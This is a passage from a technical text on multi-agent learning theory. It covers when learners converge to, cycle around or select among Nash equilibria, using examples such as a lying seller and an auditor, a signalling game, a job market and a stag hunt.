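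Milionis and colleagues also use a demanding definition of convergence, under which a rule converges in a game only if the chain recurrent profiles are exactly the Nash equilibria. A profile is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return there with the help of nudges along the way, however small the nudges are required to be. This includes profiles at rest, profiles on a cycle, and profiles on a route that rounding errors could close into a cycle. The mathematician Charles Conley proved that every such system eventually approaches its chain recurrent profiles.

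Their counterexample is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens published in 1986.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| B | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

For either player, A is always a best response. B is equally good only if the opponent never plays A, and C only if the opponent never plays C. These ties create six pure equilibria: (A, A), (C, A), (C, B), (B, B), (B, C) and (A, C). A single player can move from each one to the next, and from the last back to the first, by shifting probability from one action to another, and every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a ring with six sides.

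Each player's policy has two free numbers, because its three probabilities must add to 1, so the policy profiles together fill a four-dimensional solid. Unlike the ring, this solid has no hole. If a rule converged in this game, it would carry the whole solid into a thin tube around the ring, and because the rule is continuous, it could not tear the solid on the way. A loop that runs once around the ring can shrink to a point inside the solid. The rule would carry every stage of that shrinking into the tube, so the loop would shrink to a point there too. The tube's hole makes this impossible, so no such rule exists. For the same reason, nobody can pull a rubber disc onto its own rim without tearing it.

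The abstract of *Nash, Conley, and Computation* makes a stronger claim, that under any dynamics some starting points do not end up at an equilibrium. This is true only under the strict definition. As Biggar and colleagues explain, a rule can send every profile straight towards one chosen equilibrium, even in the Kohlberg–Mertens game. The rule fails the strict definition because, starting from another equilibrium, nudges could take play off the ring, along the straight line to the target, and back around the ring to where it started.

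The game is also degenerate, meaning it depends on exact ties between payoffs. Milionis and colleagues prove that every nondegenerate game has a convergent rule, in which the players again head straight for one chosen equilibrium. They extend the impossibility to approximate equilibria, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by switching strategy. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria still form a ring for ε up to about 0.09, even if the payoffs change slightly, so this result doesn't depend on exact ties. But it rules out only learning rules whose chain recurrent profiles are exactly the approximate equilibria. Someone who just wants play to finish near some equilibrium can still use the straight-line rule in nearby nondegenerate games.

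### The cost of each step

The straight-line rule is a poor model of learning because someone has to find the equilibrium before the players can take their first step towards it. In a two-player game, the hard part is working out which set of actions each player uses. Once we know that, we can find the probabilities by solving linear equations, as we did for the seller and the auditor. If each player has 3 actions, there are 49 possible pairs of sets. With 20 actions each, there are over a trillion. There are better methods than trying every pair, but nobody knows one that is fast in every game.

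Computer scientists describe this difficulty with a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in the class has a solution, but the proof that it exists gives no quick way to find it. Finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. If PPAD equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, then all of these problems have fast methods. Most researchers expect that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

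If players always reached an equilibrium in a reasonable number of steps, each requiring little computation, we could find equilibria efficiently by simulating the players, so P would equal PPAD. Unless P equals PPAD, every learning rule with such steps fails to reach equilibrium or takes impractically long in some games. This argument does not rule out a learning rule that always converges but sometimes needs exponentially many of these steps.

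Biggar and colleagues try to exclude such rules too, in nondegenerate games and under weaker definitions of convergence. Their most basic definition requires only that play from every starting point approaches a limit, and that the limit is a Nash equilibrium. A stricter version adds a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until play reaches an equilibrium. They obtain three results, each of which depends on an unproven assumption:

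- If we could cheaply compute the steps of the straight-line rule for every game, then P = PPAD. A single step reveals a line with an equilibrium on it, and Biggar and colleagues prove that searching a line takes only polynomial time.
- They construct a second family of rules, which divides the profiles into regions and guides play to a different equilibrium in each. Cheap steps for these rules would give a quick randomised test of whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That would imply NP = RP, which most researchers also consider unlikely.
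- If any convergent rule had both cheap steps and a Lyapunov function that is cheap to compute, PPAD would equal a class called CLS, which researchers widely believe to be smaller.

The general claim, that a convergent rule with easily computed steps for every game would imply P = PPAD, is a conjecture. Biggar and colleagues explain why it may be hard to prove. The usual strategy would be to query the rule at various profiles and deduce an equilibrium from the answers. They show that an adversary could answer any polynomial number of queries consistently with some convergent rule without revealing anything useful for finding an equilibrium.

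### Games with several states

In a Markov game, the state changes with the players' actions. In a stationary equilibrium, each player's policy depends only on the current state. Value iteration is a natural way to look for such an equilibrium. It starts with a guess at each state's value to each player and uses the guess to compute Q-values for all actions. It then finds an equilibrium of the one-shot game in each state with the Q-values as payoffs, updates the state values, and repeats. This works for a single agent, for teams with a shared reward, and for two-player zero-sum games.

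In *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman show that it fails in a game with two states and two actions. Only one player has a choice in each state. Each cell lists Player 1's reward first, and the discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Who chooses | Keep (stay here) | Send (go to the other state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

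If Player 1 sends, Player 2 prefers to send. Player 1 then prefers to keep, so Player 2 prefers to keep, and Player 1 prefers to send again. In the only stationary equilibrium, Player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and Player 2 sends with probability 5/12. The players have to randomise even though each sees everything that has happened.

At this equilibrium, each player's two actions both have a Q-value of 4 for that player, so neither player can tell from the Q-values how often to send. Suppose we add 0.25 to Player 1's reward for sending, and another 0.25 to its reward when Player 2 keeps. All the equilibrium Q-values stay the same, but Player 2 must now send half the time instead of 5/12. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this type has a counterpart with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium, so no method can recover the equilibrium from Q-values alone. They suggest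 that also storing state values might avoid the problem. The result does not cover policy gradient methods, which adjust probabilities directly.

These failures occur in randomly generated games as well as specially constructed ones. Zinkevich and colleagues ran eight variants of value iteration on random games in which both players move at once. In 26% of the games with ten states and three actions, none of the variants reached a stationary equilibrium. One variant nearly always ended up repeating a fixed sequence of policies when it did not settle.

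### Games in which learners do converge

Two-player zero-sum games have the best guarantees, and the reason takes only a few lines. A player's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round by playing the best single fixed action throughout. Let u be Player 1's payoff, so that Player 2 receives −u. Write x̄ and ȳ for the two players' time averages and ū for the average payoff that Player 1 actually earned. The regrets are then

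Player 1: maxₓ u(x, ȳ) − ū

Player 2: ū − min_y u(x̄, y)

When we add the two regrets, ū cancels, leaving exactly the total that the two players could gain by deviating from the profile (x̄, ȳ). If both regrets shrink to zero, so does this total, and the time averages approach equilibrium. Multiplicative weights with suitable step sizes makes both regrets shrink to zero. In Shapley's game the payoffs do not cancel, so the argument fails. Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee covers only the averages, and the policies may still be changing at the end of training. Milionis and colleagues mention newer algorithms, such as optimistic mirror descent, that bring the policies themselves to equilibrium in zero-sum games.

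Potential games offer a different guarantee, that players who improve one at a time eventually reach a pure equilibrium. In such a game, one function of the players' actions rises whenever a single player makes a change that benefits itself. Teams with a shared reward are the simplest example. Because each improvement raises the function, the players can never return to an earlier combination of actions. There are finitely many combinations, so they must eventually stop, which happens only when no player can improve alone. The guarantee can fail if players move simultaneously. For example, two players who want to match but have chosen different actions can both switch at once, and keep mismatching forever.

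Potential games are rare, but *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) shows that play can converge to a pure equilibrium in other games too. A game is connected if it has a pure equilibrium and the players can reach every pure equilibrium from every non-equilibrium combination of actions by best-responding one at a time. Among n-player games that have a pure equilibrium and in which no player is ever indifferent between two of its actions, the fraction that are connected is at least 1 − e^(−cn), provided that no player has more than δ√(n/log n) actions. Here c and δ are positive constants.

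In a connected game, a simple uncoupled rule is enough to reach equilibrium. In each round, every player independently either switches to a best response or, with some fixed probability, stays put. Sometimes only one player switches, so any path of single best responses can occur by chance, and the players eventually follow one to an equilibrium. This is compatible with Hart and Mas-Colell's results because the rule still fails in a small fraction of games. Johnston and colleagues do not address how long convergence takes, and their theorem concerns games with many players and relatively few actions. If the number of players stays fixed and the number of actions grows, the fraction of games that are connected approaches a limit below 1.

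Yongacoglu and colleagues prove a weaker result that covers every finite game without states. They study sequences of policy profiles in which any player who is already best-responding keeps its policy, while the others may switch to any policy. From every starting profile, some such sequence reaches a Nash equilibrium in at most as many steps as there are players. Their construction first increases the number of players who are not best-responding, because those players are free to change policy.

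For example, suppose the seller always lies and the auditor always trusts. The seller is best-responding and may not move. If the auditor starts checking 75% of reports, the seller would do better to be honest and the auditor would do better to check everything, so both may now move. They can then jump together to the equilibrium, where the seller lies 20% of the time and the auditor checks 50% of reports. The analyst has to know the equilibrium already to choose these moves, and Yongacoglu and colleagues warn against reading the construction as a learning algorithm. The theorem shows that players who experiment only when dissatisfied always have a path to equilibrium. But players who draw policies at random have zero probability of choosing exactly 20% and 50%. A practical version would let players stop when they are close to a best response, and it is an open question whether the theorem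 would still hold then.

### Worst cases and ordinary games

A single game where a learning rule fails is enough to show that the rule doesn't reach equilibrium in every game, and that game may look nothing like the ones that matter in practice. Johnston and colleagues compare this to the simplex algorithm, a standard optimisation method that is very slow on specially constructed inputs but usually fast on real ones. On this view, Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem describes the worst case, and learning is much easier in most games with a pure equilibrium.

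Games about deception, however, are not typical random games. The seller and the auditor have no pure equilibrium, so the result about connected games does not apply to them. Ties are also more common in games with several stages than in tables of random payoffs, which almost never have any. In the signaller's game, for example, several of the target's policies tie if every signaller defends. This breaks the assumption that players are never indifferent, but the Kohlberg–Mertens argument still does not apply, because the signaller's equilibria lie along separate line segments instead of a ring.

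Each convergence guarantee applies to a particular combination of game and learning rule. Fictitious play would bring the seller's average rate of lying to the equilibrium rate of 20%, but the equations above show that two policy gradient learners in the same game are not pulled towards equilibrium. An analyst who wants to assume equilibrium therefore has to check the training algorithm as well as the payoffs.

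Whether learners should aim for equilibrium at all is also debatable. Shoham and colleagues point out that a policy for a repeated game must specify what to do after every possible history of play. Because nobody can consider all such policies, they expect equilibria to be less useful for predicting or choosing behaviour in complex games. Approximate equilibria have still helped programmers write strong poker programs, so Shoham and colleagues do not dismiss the concept. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, goes further and replies that multi-agent learning includes problems that game theory cannot usefully frame.

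Shoham and colleagues also complain that researchers pursue different goals without saying which. Convergence is essential for someone training agents to compute an equilibrium, but it matters less to someone who wants an agent to earn as much as possible, since an agent can sometimes gain by not best-responding if this changes what its opponent learns. Someone forecasting how often a trained seller will lie needs to know what the seller's algorithm does against the auditor it faces, even if the two never converge.

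## Learners that cycle instead of settling

Simple learners circle the equilibrium of the seller and auditor game when they start close to it. To find out what happens further away, we have to pick one learning rule and follow it exactly. The easiest to follow is the replicator dynamics, the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size shrinks towards zero. Biologists use the same equations to model evolution, where a type spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the population average.

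### One lap of the seller and auditor game

As before, the seller lies with probability p and the auditor checks with probability q. The replicator dynamics take the two slopes that the policy gradient learners followed, 1 − 2q and 2.5p − 0.5, and multiply each by a factor that shrinks as the agent's policy nears 0% or 100%:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 2q)

dq/dt = q(1 − q)(2.5p − 0.5)

If we divide one equation by the other and collect the terms in q on the left, we get

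(1 − 2q)/(q(1 − q)) dq = (2.5p − 0.5)/(p(1 − p)) dp

Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

H = ln q + ln(1 − q) + 0.5 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p)

never changes during play. H is highest at the equilibrium and falls away in every direction, so its contours are closed loops around the equilibrium. Agents that start on one of these loops stay on it for ever.

Suppose the seller starts by lying 50% of the time and the auditor starts by checking 50% of reports. The auditor gains by checking more, and the seller then gains by lying less. By the time lying has fallen to 20%, the auditor is checking 81% of reports, so lying keeps falling. It reaches its minimum of 3.6% when checking is back down to 50%. Checking then falls further, to 19%, while the seller starts to lie more. Both rates return to 50%, and the cycle repeats.

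Over a lap, p and q average exactly their equilibrium values. The log-odds of checking, ln(q/(1 − q)), change at the rate 2.5p − 0.5. Since q ends the lap where it began, these changes add up to zero, so p averages 0.2. The same argument applied to the seller's log-odds gives an average of 0.5 for q. The utilities also average their equilibrium values, 0 for the seller and −0.4 for the auditor, so someone looking only at average rewards over training would see no sign of the cycle.

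A developer, however, deploys a checkpoint, a copy of the policy saved at one moment. On this loop, the seller's rate of lying is within five percentage points of the equilibrium rate of 20% only about 13% of the time. It is below 10% about 43% of the time and above 40% about 19% of the time. The equilibrium is therefore the right forecast for a regulator who counts lies over a long period in which both agents keep learning, but a poor one for a customer who buys a seller that no longer learns.

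Testing a single checkpoint is more misleading when the cycle is wider. In the cycle where the seller's lying rate peaks at 90%, it falls as low as about 0.009%, or one report in 11,000. Someone who tested a checkpoint from that low point on 1,000 reports would probably find no lies, although a seller saved half a cycle later would lie almost constantly.

Cycling also changes the predicted effect of a heavier fine. Suppose the agents are at equilibrium when the penalty for a detected lie rises from 1 to 3. The auditor is still checking half of all reports, twice the new equilibrium rate, so the agents start to circle the new equilibrium. The seller's rate of lying, which had been steady, now swings between about 3% and 51%. The equilibrium calculation correctly predicts that the average rate of lying will not change, but it does not predict these swings.

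### Recurrence and outward drift

Circling also occurs in other games and under other learning rules. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of rules known as "follow the regularised leader". Each agent adds up what every action would have earned so far, then plays the policy that maximises the expected total minus a penalty. The penalty, or regulariser, stops the agent from jumping to the action with the highest total. One choice of penalty gives the replicator dynamics and another gives a form of gradient ascent.

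They prove that these rules are recurrent in every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different penalties.

We can see why in the seller and auditor game by plotting log-odds instead of probabilities. The seller's log-odds move at a speed that depends only on q, and the auditor's at a speed that depends only on p. Such a flow can stretch or bend a patch of starting points but can't change its area, so the patch never shrinks to a single point. The quantity H keeps play from escaping to infinity. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that a flow that preserves area and stays bounded must keep returning near its starting points.

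The seller and auditor game behaves like a zero-sum game, although it is not one. An agent learns only from differences in utility between its own actions, so we can ignore any part of its utility that depends only on the other agent's action. If we then multiply the seller's utilities by 1.25, the two agents' utilities sum to zero.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues find that in zero-sum games where no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually abandon the actions that no equilibrium uses and cycle among the rest indefinitely. They settle only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. An analyst could therefore still use equilibrium to predict which actions the agents will abandon, but not how often they will play the others.

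These results apply to continuous time, but real training moves in steps. Each step follows the loop's direction at its starting point, and because the loop curves, the step lands slightly outside it. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, prove that multiplicative weights moves away from an equilibrium that uses every action and towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. The result also holds when agents use different step sizes, and for some step sizes that decrease over time. It extends to gradient descent and to networks of agents in zero-sum games.

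When the seller and the auditor use a step size of 0.1, a small gap between their play and the equilibrium grows by about 0.1% per round, so it doubles every 690 rounds, or roughly every five laps.

Sampling actions does not make the learners settle either. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) covers agents that respond to actions drawn from each other's policies, with fixed learning rates. In two-player games, play again approaches the boundary, so at almost any late point in training, at least one agent has a near-zero probability of playing one of its actions. If the equilibrium requires the agents to randomise, longer training therefore makes a checkpoint less likely to resemble it.

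### Chaos in larger games

The seller and the auditor each adjust only one number, so their learning can't be chaotic in continuous time. Agents with more actions can behave in more complex ways. Galla and Farmer (2011) simulated pairs of learners in random games with 50 actions per player in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*. Each learner keeps a running score for every action and plays higher-scoring actions more often. After each round, it multiplies each old score by 1 − α and adds what that action would have earned against the opponent's current policy.

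Galla and Farmer varied two parameters. The first, α, sets how fast the learners forget. At α = 0, they weigh all past rounds equally, as in the replicator dynamics. The second, Γ, is the correlation between the players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 the game is zero-sum, and at Γ = 0 the players' payoffs are independent. In the main simulations, Galla and Farmer kept a third parameter, the sensitivity of play to the scores, at 0.01.

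Play tended to reach a fixed point when the game was close to zero-sum and the learners forgot quickly. When the players' payoffs were uncorrelated and memories were long, it usually ended in a cycle or in chaos, where runs that start from almost identical policies become completely different. Galla and Farmer could not explain why the most complicated behaviour occurred with long memories and a payoff correlation of about −0.6. In one example, the learners would play an action often for a short time and then almost never, with its probability falling as low as 10⁻⁷².

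Payoffs in the chaotic games alternated between quiet stretches and sudden large swings, so a flat reward curve is weak evidence that training has finished. Some runs also fluctuated for a long time before settling at a fixed point, so an observer could wrongly conclude that a run will never settle.

Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method, because a learner would need an impossible amount of past data to predict its opponent. They did not prove this, and they tested only one family of learning rules. Their random payoffs also lack the structure of a real task. But the pattern extends beyond two players. In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016), which used the same kind of learner, complex behaviour became more likely as the number of players rose. When the players' payoffs were positively correlated, the complexity took the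 form of many fixed points instead of cycles or chaos.

When learners cycle, a forecaster can usefully report the range of policies they pass through. But if the learning dynamics are chaotic, even a forecaster with a perfect model of the learning rule could not predict which policy a given training run will hold at a given time. The forecaster could at best estimate how often each kind of policy occurs.

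### Policy gradient with a shared system to control

The games so far have been, in effect, zero-sum, and the averages have at least stayed at equilibrium. In general-sum games the averages can drift away too, as Daskalakis and colleagues proved for Shapley's game. Policy gradient has the same problem in the linear-quadratic game, a standard model from control engineering.

In this model, several players push on one system, such as two engines on a ship whose operators mind different kinds of deviation from course. With two players, the state z changes according to

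z(t + 1) = A z(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

where u₁ and u₂ are the players' inputs and the matrices A, B₁ and B₂ describe the system. Each player's policy is a matrix that turns the current state into an input, and its cost is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the input. With only one player, policy gradient finds the best policy.

*Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) proves that, under mild conditions, policy gradient in linear quadratic games can come to rest only at Nash equilibria. But some of these equilibria are saddle points of the learning process, which play can approach from certain directions but moves away from in others. Players that start at random near such an equilibrium have zero probability of converging to it, even with very small steps.

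To see how common this is, Mazumdar and colleagues generated two-player games with a two-dimensional state. For each setting of the other parameters, they drew 1,000 random matrices A, computed an equilibrium of each game, and checked whether it was a saddle. Between 0% and 25% of the equilibria were saddles, depending on the setting. The share was at least 5% throughout the two sweeps that varied the players' costs.

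In a third sweep, they varied how the second player's input affects the state and found no failures. This is puzzling because that sweep passes through or very near a setting where they had found failures in the other sweeps. The shares are also percentages of randomly generated games, so they show that failures are easy to find, but not how often a real control problem would have one.

Mazumdar and colleagues then trained the players in two of the failing games, starting close to equilibrium. In both, the players moved away and ended up on a stable cycle, which they also reached from other starting points. Neither their final policies nor their average policies matched the equilibrium, so an analyst would have to simulate training in these games to find out what the players do.

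### Updates built to converge

Small changes to the learning rule can remove cycling. In an optimistic update, each agent guesses that the next round's payoffs will resemble the last round's, counts them in advance, and corrects the guess when the real payoffs arrive. To do this, the agent adds twice the latest payoffs to its totals and subtracts the previous round's. If the auditor has just begun to check more, the seller extrapolates the change and backs off early, which turns the path inwards, towards the equilibrium.

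*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) shows that an optimistic version of multiplicative weights converges to equilibrium in the last iterate in zero-sum games, meaning that the policies themselves settle, not only their averages.

Another remedy is to give each agent a small bonus for randomness, which pulls its policy away from 0% and 100%. This is also called regularisation, but unlike the penalty in "follow the regularised leader", the bonus applies afresh in every round and changes the agent's objective. The table compares these options for the seller and the auditor, using multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.1. The bonus is 0.1 times the policy's entropy, a standard measure of randomness. The middle column describes play that is already close to the resting point.

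| Learning rule | Gap to the resting point | Resting point (lying, checking) |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents ordinary | Doubles every 690 rounds | 20%, 50% |
| One agent optimistic | Doubles every 350,000 rounds | 20%, 50% |
| Both agents optimistic | Halves every 690 rounds | 20%, 50% |
| Both agents ordinary, with bonus | Halves every 77 rounds | 21%, 57% |

The entropy bonus makes the agents settle fastest, but not at the Nash equilibrium. If we raise it to 0.5 times the entropy, they settle at 34% lying and 67% checking. Forgetting has the same effect as the bonus in these equations, so the fixed points that Galla and Farmer's forgetful learners reached were not generally exact Nash equilibria either. A developer can reduce the error by shrinking the bonus, but the agents then converge more slowly.

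The row with one optimistic agent matters when different companies train the seller and the auditor. Either company can slow the drift to almost nothing by changing its own algorithm, but the agents converge only if both companies change theirs.

Until recently, most guarantees of this kind covered only two-player zero-sum games. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) extends them to harmonic games, which can have any number of players. In these games, the players' gains and losses from switching actions cancel out at every combination of actions, once each action has a suitable fixed weight.

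The seller and auditor game is harmonic because the players' gains and losses from switching actions, weighted by the action switched to, cancel at every combination of actions. The weights are 1 for honesty, 0.25 for lying, and 0.5 each for checking and trusting. For example, when the seller lies and the auditor trusts, the seller would lose 1 by switching to honesty and the auditor would gain 2 by switching to checking, so the weighted sum is 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.

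Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that optimistic learners in harmonic games approach an equilibrium exponentially fast if they use a small enough constant step size and the game meets a mild condition, which every two-player game satisfies. The bound on the distance to equilibrium after t rounds shrinks like exp(−γη²t), where η is the step size and γ depends on the game. Because η is squared, halving the step size makes the guaranteed convergence four times slower. For ordinary learners, they show that the distance grows exponentially in two-player games and in networks of pairwise games.

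Harmonic games describe pure conflict, but many games about deception do not. At the equilibrium of the signaller's game where every signaller defends, switching to honesty would lower the signaller's payoff by 0.1. No switch by either agent would produce a gain to offset that loss, so the game is not harmonic and the theorem does not apply.

Theorists can split the incentives in any finite game into a harmonic part and a part that behaves like a potential game, but guarantees for each part alone do not guarantee the same for the whole game. Ordinary updates do not always fail, however. Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite a 2026 result that ordinary multiplicative weights settles in symmetric games with two players and two actions.

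Other recent work brings the theory closer to how developers train AI systems, for example by studying how to learn from human preferences that are circular, where people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A. Researchers can treat this as a zero-sum game between two policies, each rewarded for producing the preferred answer. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that optimistic multiplicative weights converges exponentially fast in such a game, after an initial phase, if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. Most earlier algorithms for this problem used regularisation, so they converged to the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

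The guarantees are much weaker for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took, as most reinforcement learners do. In the first high-probability result for zero-sum games in this setting, from 2023, the error shrinks like T^(−1/8) over T rounds, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) improves on that rate for a broad class of zero-sum problems, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many rounds. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) addresses the same question for zero-sum games with several states.

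An analyst has good reason to assume equilibrium if the game is close to pure conflict and both developers use an algorithm designed to converge. The assumption is harder to justify if the agents see only their own rewards, because the guaranteed convergence may take more rounds than anyone will run.

### Cycling in deep networks

Direct evidence from neural networks is more limited than the theory. In *Addressing Rotational Learning Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sidahmed and Chavdarova (2024) trained agents on rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. They used two common deep learning algorithms, MADDPG and MATD3. Both train one network to choose actions and others to estimate how good those actions are, and the estimating networks see what all the agents do. They trained the agents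 for 60,000 episodes from each of ten random starting points.

With the usual optimiser, the agents' policies eventually moved away from the equilibrium in both games. Sidahmed and Chavdarova then added a step called lookahead, which periodically moves every network partway back towards an earlier saved copy. This averaging damps rotation, and the agents finished close to equilibrium. Extragradient, a method closely related to optimistic updates, did only slightly better than the usual optimiser, despite its good theoretical guarantees.

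Rewards were a poor guide to how close the agents were to equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the ordinary agents' rewards levelled off late in training because both kept choosing from the same few actions and tying. A better opponent could have beaten them easily. The agents trained with lookahead chose among the actions almost evenly at random, as the equilibrium requires, but their rewards kept fluctuating.

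The same experiments include a small deception game in which two cooperating agents know which of two landmarks is the target and try to reach it without revealing it to an adversary. Sidahmed and Chavdarova treat a 50% win rate for the adversary as the sign of equilibrium. The adversary won 45% of the time after ordinary training and 53% with lookahead, but results varied by more than ten percentage points between runs, so the difference means little. Even a win rate near 50% would not show that the agents had settled, because the average can be near 50% while the policies keep changing.

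These results fit the theory, but they give little direct evidence of cycling. Sidahmed and Chavdarova plotted the distance from equilibrium, averaged over runs, and a policy stuck far from equilibrium would also produce a large distance. Lookahead's success suggests rotation, though it could also have helped by smoothing out noise. Both matrix games are tiny, and the researchers could measure the distance only because they already knew the equilibrium. Nobody knows the equilibrium for a large model trained against a monitor, so a developer would have to look for cycling in other ways, such as saving many checkpoints and testing how often each one deceives the same fixed monitor.

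## Which equilibrium learners settle on

If a game has several equilibria, learners may settle on different ones. A convergence guarantee means that play approaches some equilibrium, but it may not specify which. An analyst can report all the equilibria, but some may involve opposite behaviour, as when weak signallers always defended in one and never defended in another. Game theorists call the question of which equilibrium agents will play "equilibrium selection". For trained agents, the answer depends on details that a diagram of the game leaves out, such as how the agents explore, how fast they learn and what they remember.

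### Three kinds of equilibrium in a job market

In the job market of Hammond and colleagues, where the firm sees a worker's degree but not their temperament, hiring someone who is hard-working with probability h earns the firm 3h − 2(1 − h) on average, and rejecting them earns it −h. The firm should therefore hire from any group in which at least a third are hard-working. If half of all workers are hard-working, the game has three kinds of equilibrium:

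| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Graduates hired | Non-graduates hired | Worker's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No degrees | Nobody | Any rate | Always | 5 |
| Some degrees | Hard workers, half the time | Always | 80% | 4 |
| All degrees | Everybody | Always | 60% or less | 3.5 |

When no workers get degrees, the firm hires every applicant, so a degree would not help. When some do, exactly a third of non-graduates are hard-working, which makes the firm willing to randomise. It hires 80% of them, which makes hard workers indifferent because an 80% chance of a job worth 5 is worth 4, the same as a certain job minus the degree's cost of 1. When all workers get degrees, the firm learns nothing from the qualification. Workers still get one because the firm would turn away many applicants without it, and this policy doesn't reduce the firm's payoff because no such applicants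 appear.

Trembling-hand perfection does not shorten this list, because some pattern of rare mistakes supports each of the three.

The choice of equilibrium affects the answers to causal questions. Suppose someone secretly sends every worker to university after the agents have chosen their policies. If the firm hires all graduates, workers earn 3.5 on average. But in the equilibrium with no degrees, the firm has never met a graduate and could treat one in any way, so the average could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5. Hammond and colleagues list the two ends of this range. If everyone instead knows in advance that a lottery will send half of the workers to university, a degree carries no information, so the firm hires everybody and the average is 4.25, whichever equilibrium the agents would otherwise have played.

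### How exploration changes what the firm learns

In the equilibrium where every worker goes to university, the firm learns how to treat non-graduates only when workers skip university while exploring. Which workers skip it depends on the exploration rule.

Suppose first that every worker skips university at the same small rate. Half of the non-graduates are then hard-working, well above the third that the firm needs, so the firm learns to hire them and the equilibrium begins to break down.

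In many algorithms, exploration depends on payoffs. Under the softmax rule, an agent picks each action with probability proportional to e^(value/T), where the temperature T sets how much it experiments. If the firm hires only graduates, skipping university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 4 and a lazy one's by 3. At a temperature of 0.5, about 0.03% of hard workers and 0.25% of lazy ones skip it. Only 12% of non-graduates are then hard-working, so the firm learns that it was right to reject them. Quantal response equilibrium likewise assumes that players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff.

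With equal-rate exploration, the outcome after the firm starts hiring non-graduates depends on how fast each side learns. Let q be the rate at which the firm hires them. A lazy worker gains by skipping university when 5q exceeds 3, which requires q above 0.6. A hard worker gains when 5q exceeds 4, which requires q above 0.8. Between those values, only lazy workers skip university, which lowers the quality of non-graduates and gives the firm a reason to hire fewer of them.

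To follow this exactly, suppose both sides use policy gradient with very small steps, and every worker must skip university at least 10% of the time. Let x_L and x_H be the probabilities that lazy and hard workers skip it, and let r be the firm's learning rate divided by the worker's. Away from the limits on these probabilities,

dq/dt = r(2x_H − x_L)

dx_L/dt = 2.5(q − 0.6)

dx_H/dt = 2.5(q − 0.8)

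As long as hard workers skip university at the 10% minimum rate and lazy workers skip it more often, the quantity 2.5(q − 0.6)² + r(x_L − 0.2)² is constant, so play moves round a loop. With equal learning rates, the firm's rate of hiring non-graduates (q) swings between 54% and 66%, and the rate at which lazy workers skip university (x_L) swings between 10% and 30%, so degrees remain common.

If the firm learns more than 20 times as fast as the worker, q passes 0.8 and keeps rising before enough lazy workers have left university to reverse the rise. Hard workers then leave too, non-graduates become good recruits again, and the firm ends up hiring everyone. Workers then attend university only through exploration. If workers have to skip university only 5% of the time, the firm must learn more than 80 times as fast for this to happen.

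The same reasoning applies to the deceptive equilibrium in the signaller's game, where every signaller defends to avoid attack. If all signallers retreat by accident at the same rate, 90% of those retreats come from strong signallers, so the target learns to spare signallers that retreat. Once it attacks fewer than half of them, weak signallers do better by retreating honestly. The target has reason to resume attacking only if weak signallers retreat at more than nine times the rate of strong ones.

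Under softmax exploration at a temperature of 0.5, however, weak signallers make 84% of the retreats, because retreating lowers their payoff by 1 and strong signallers' payoff by 3. The target keeps attacking, and weak signallers keep deceiving it. A developer might choose between these exploration rules only to speed up training, without realising that the choice affects whether the agents deceive each other.

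### Safe and risky equilibria

Starting policies also affect which equilibrium learners reach. In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Each earns 5 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who hunts stag alone earns 0. A hunter who chooses hare earns 3 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria, and both hunters prefer the first.

If a hunter expects the other to choose stag with probability s, stag earns 5s on average, so it beats hare only if s is above 0.6. Hare is the best response to a wider range of expectations, a property John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called "risk dominance". In a game with two players and two actions, we can test for it by multiplying the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to switch away from the equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Here it is hare, because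 each hunter would lose 3 by switching from hare, for a product of 9, but only 2 by switching from stag, for a product of 4.

In a stag hunt, two policy gradient learners that start by choosing each action half the time will end up hunting hare, because the expected payoff is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 for stag and 3 for hare. Two learners with equal learning rates and random starting policies end up hunting stag about 32% of the time.

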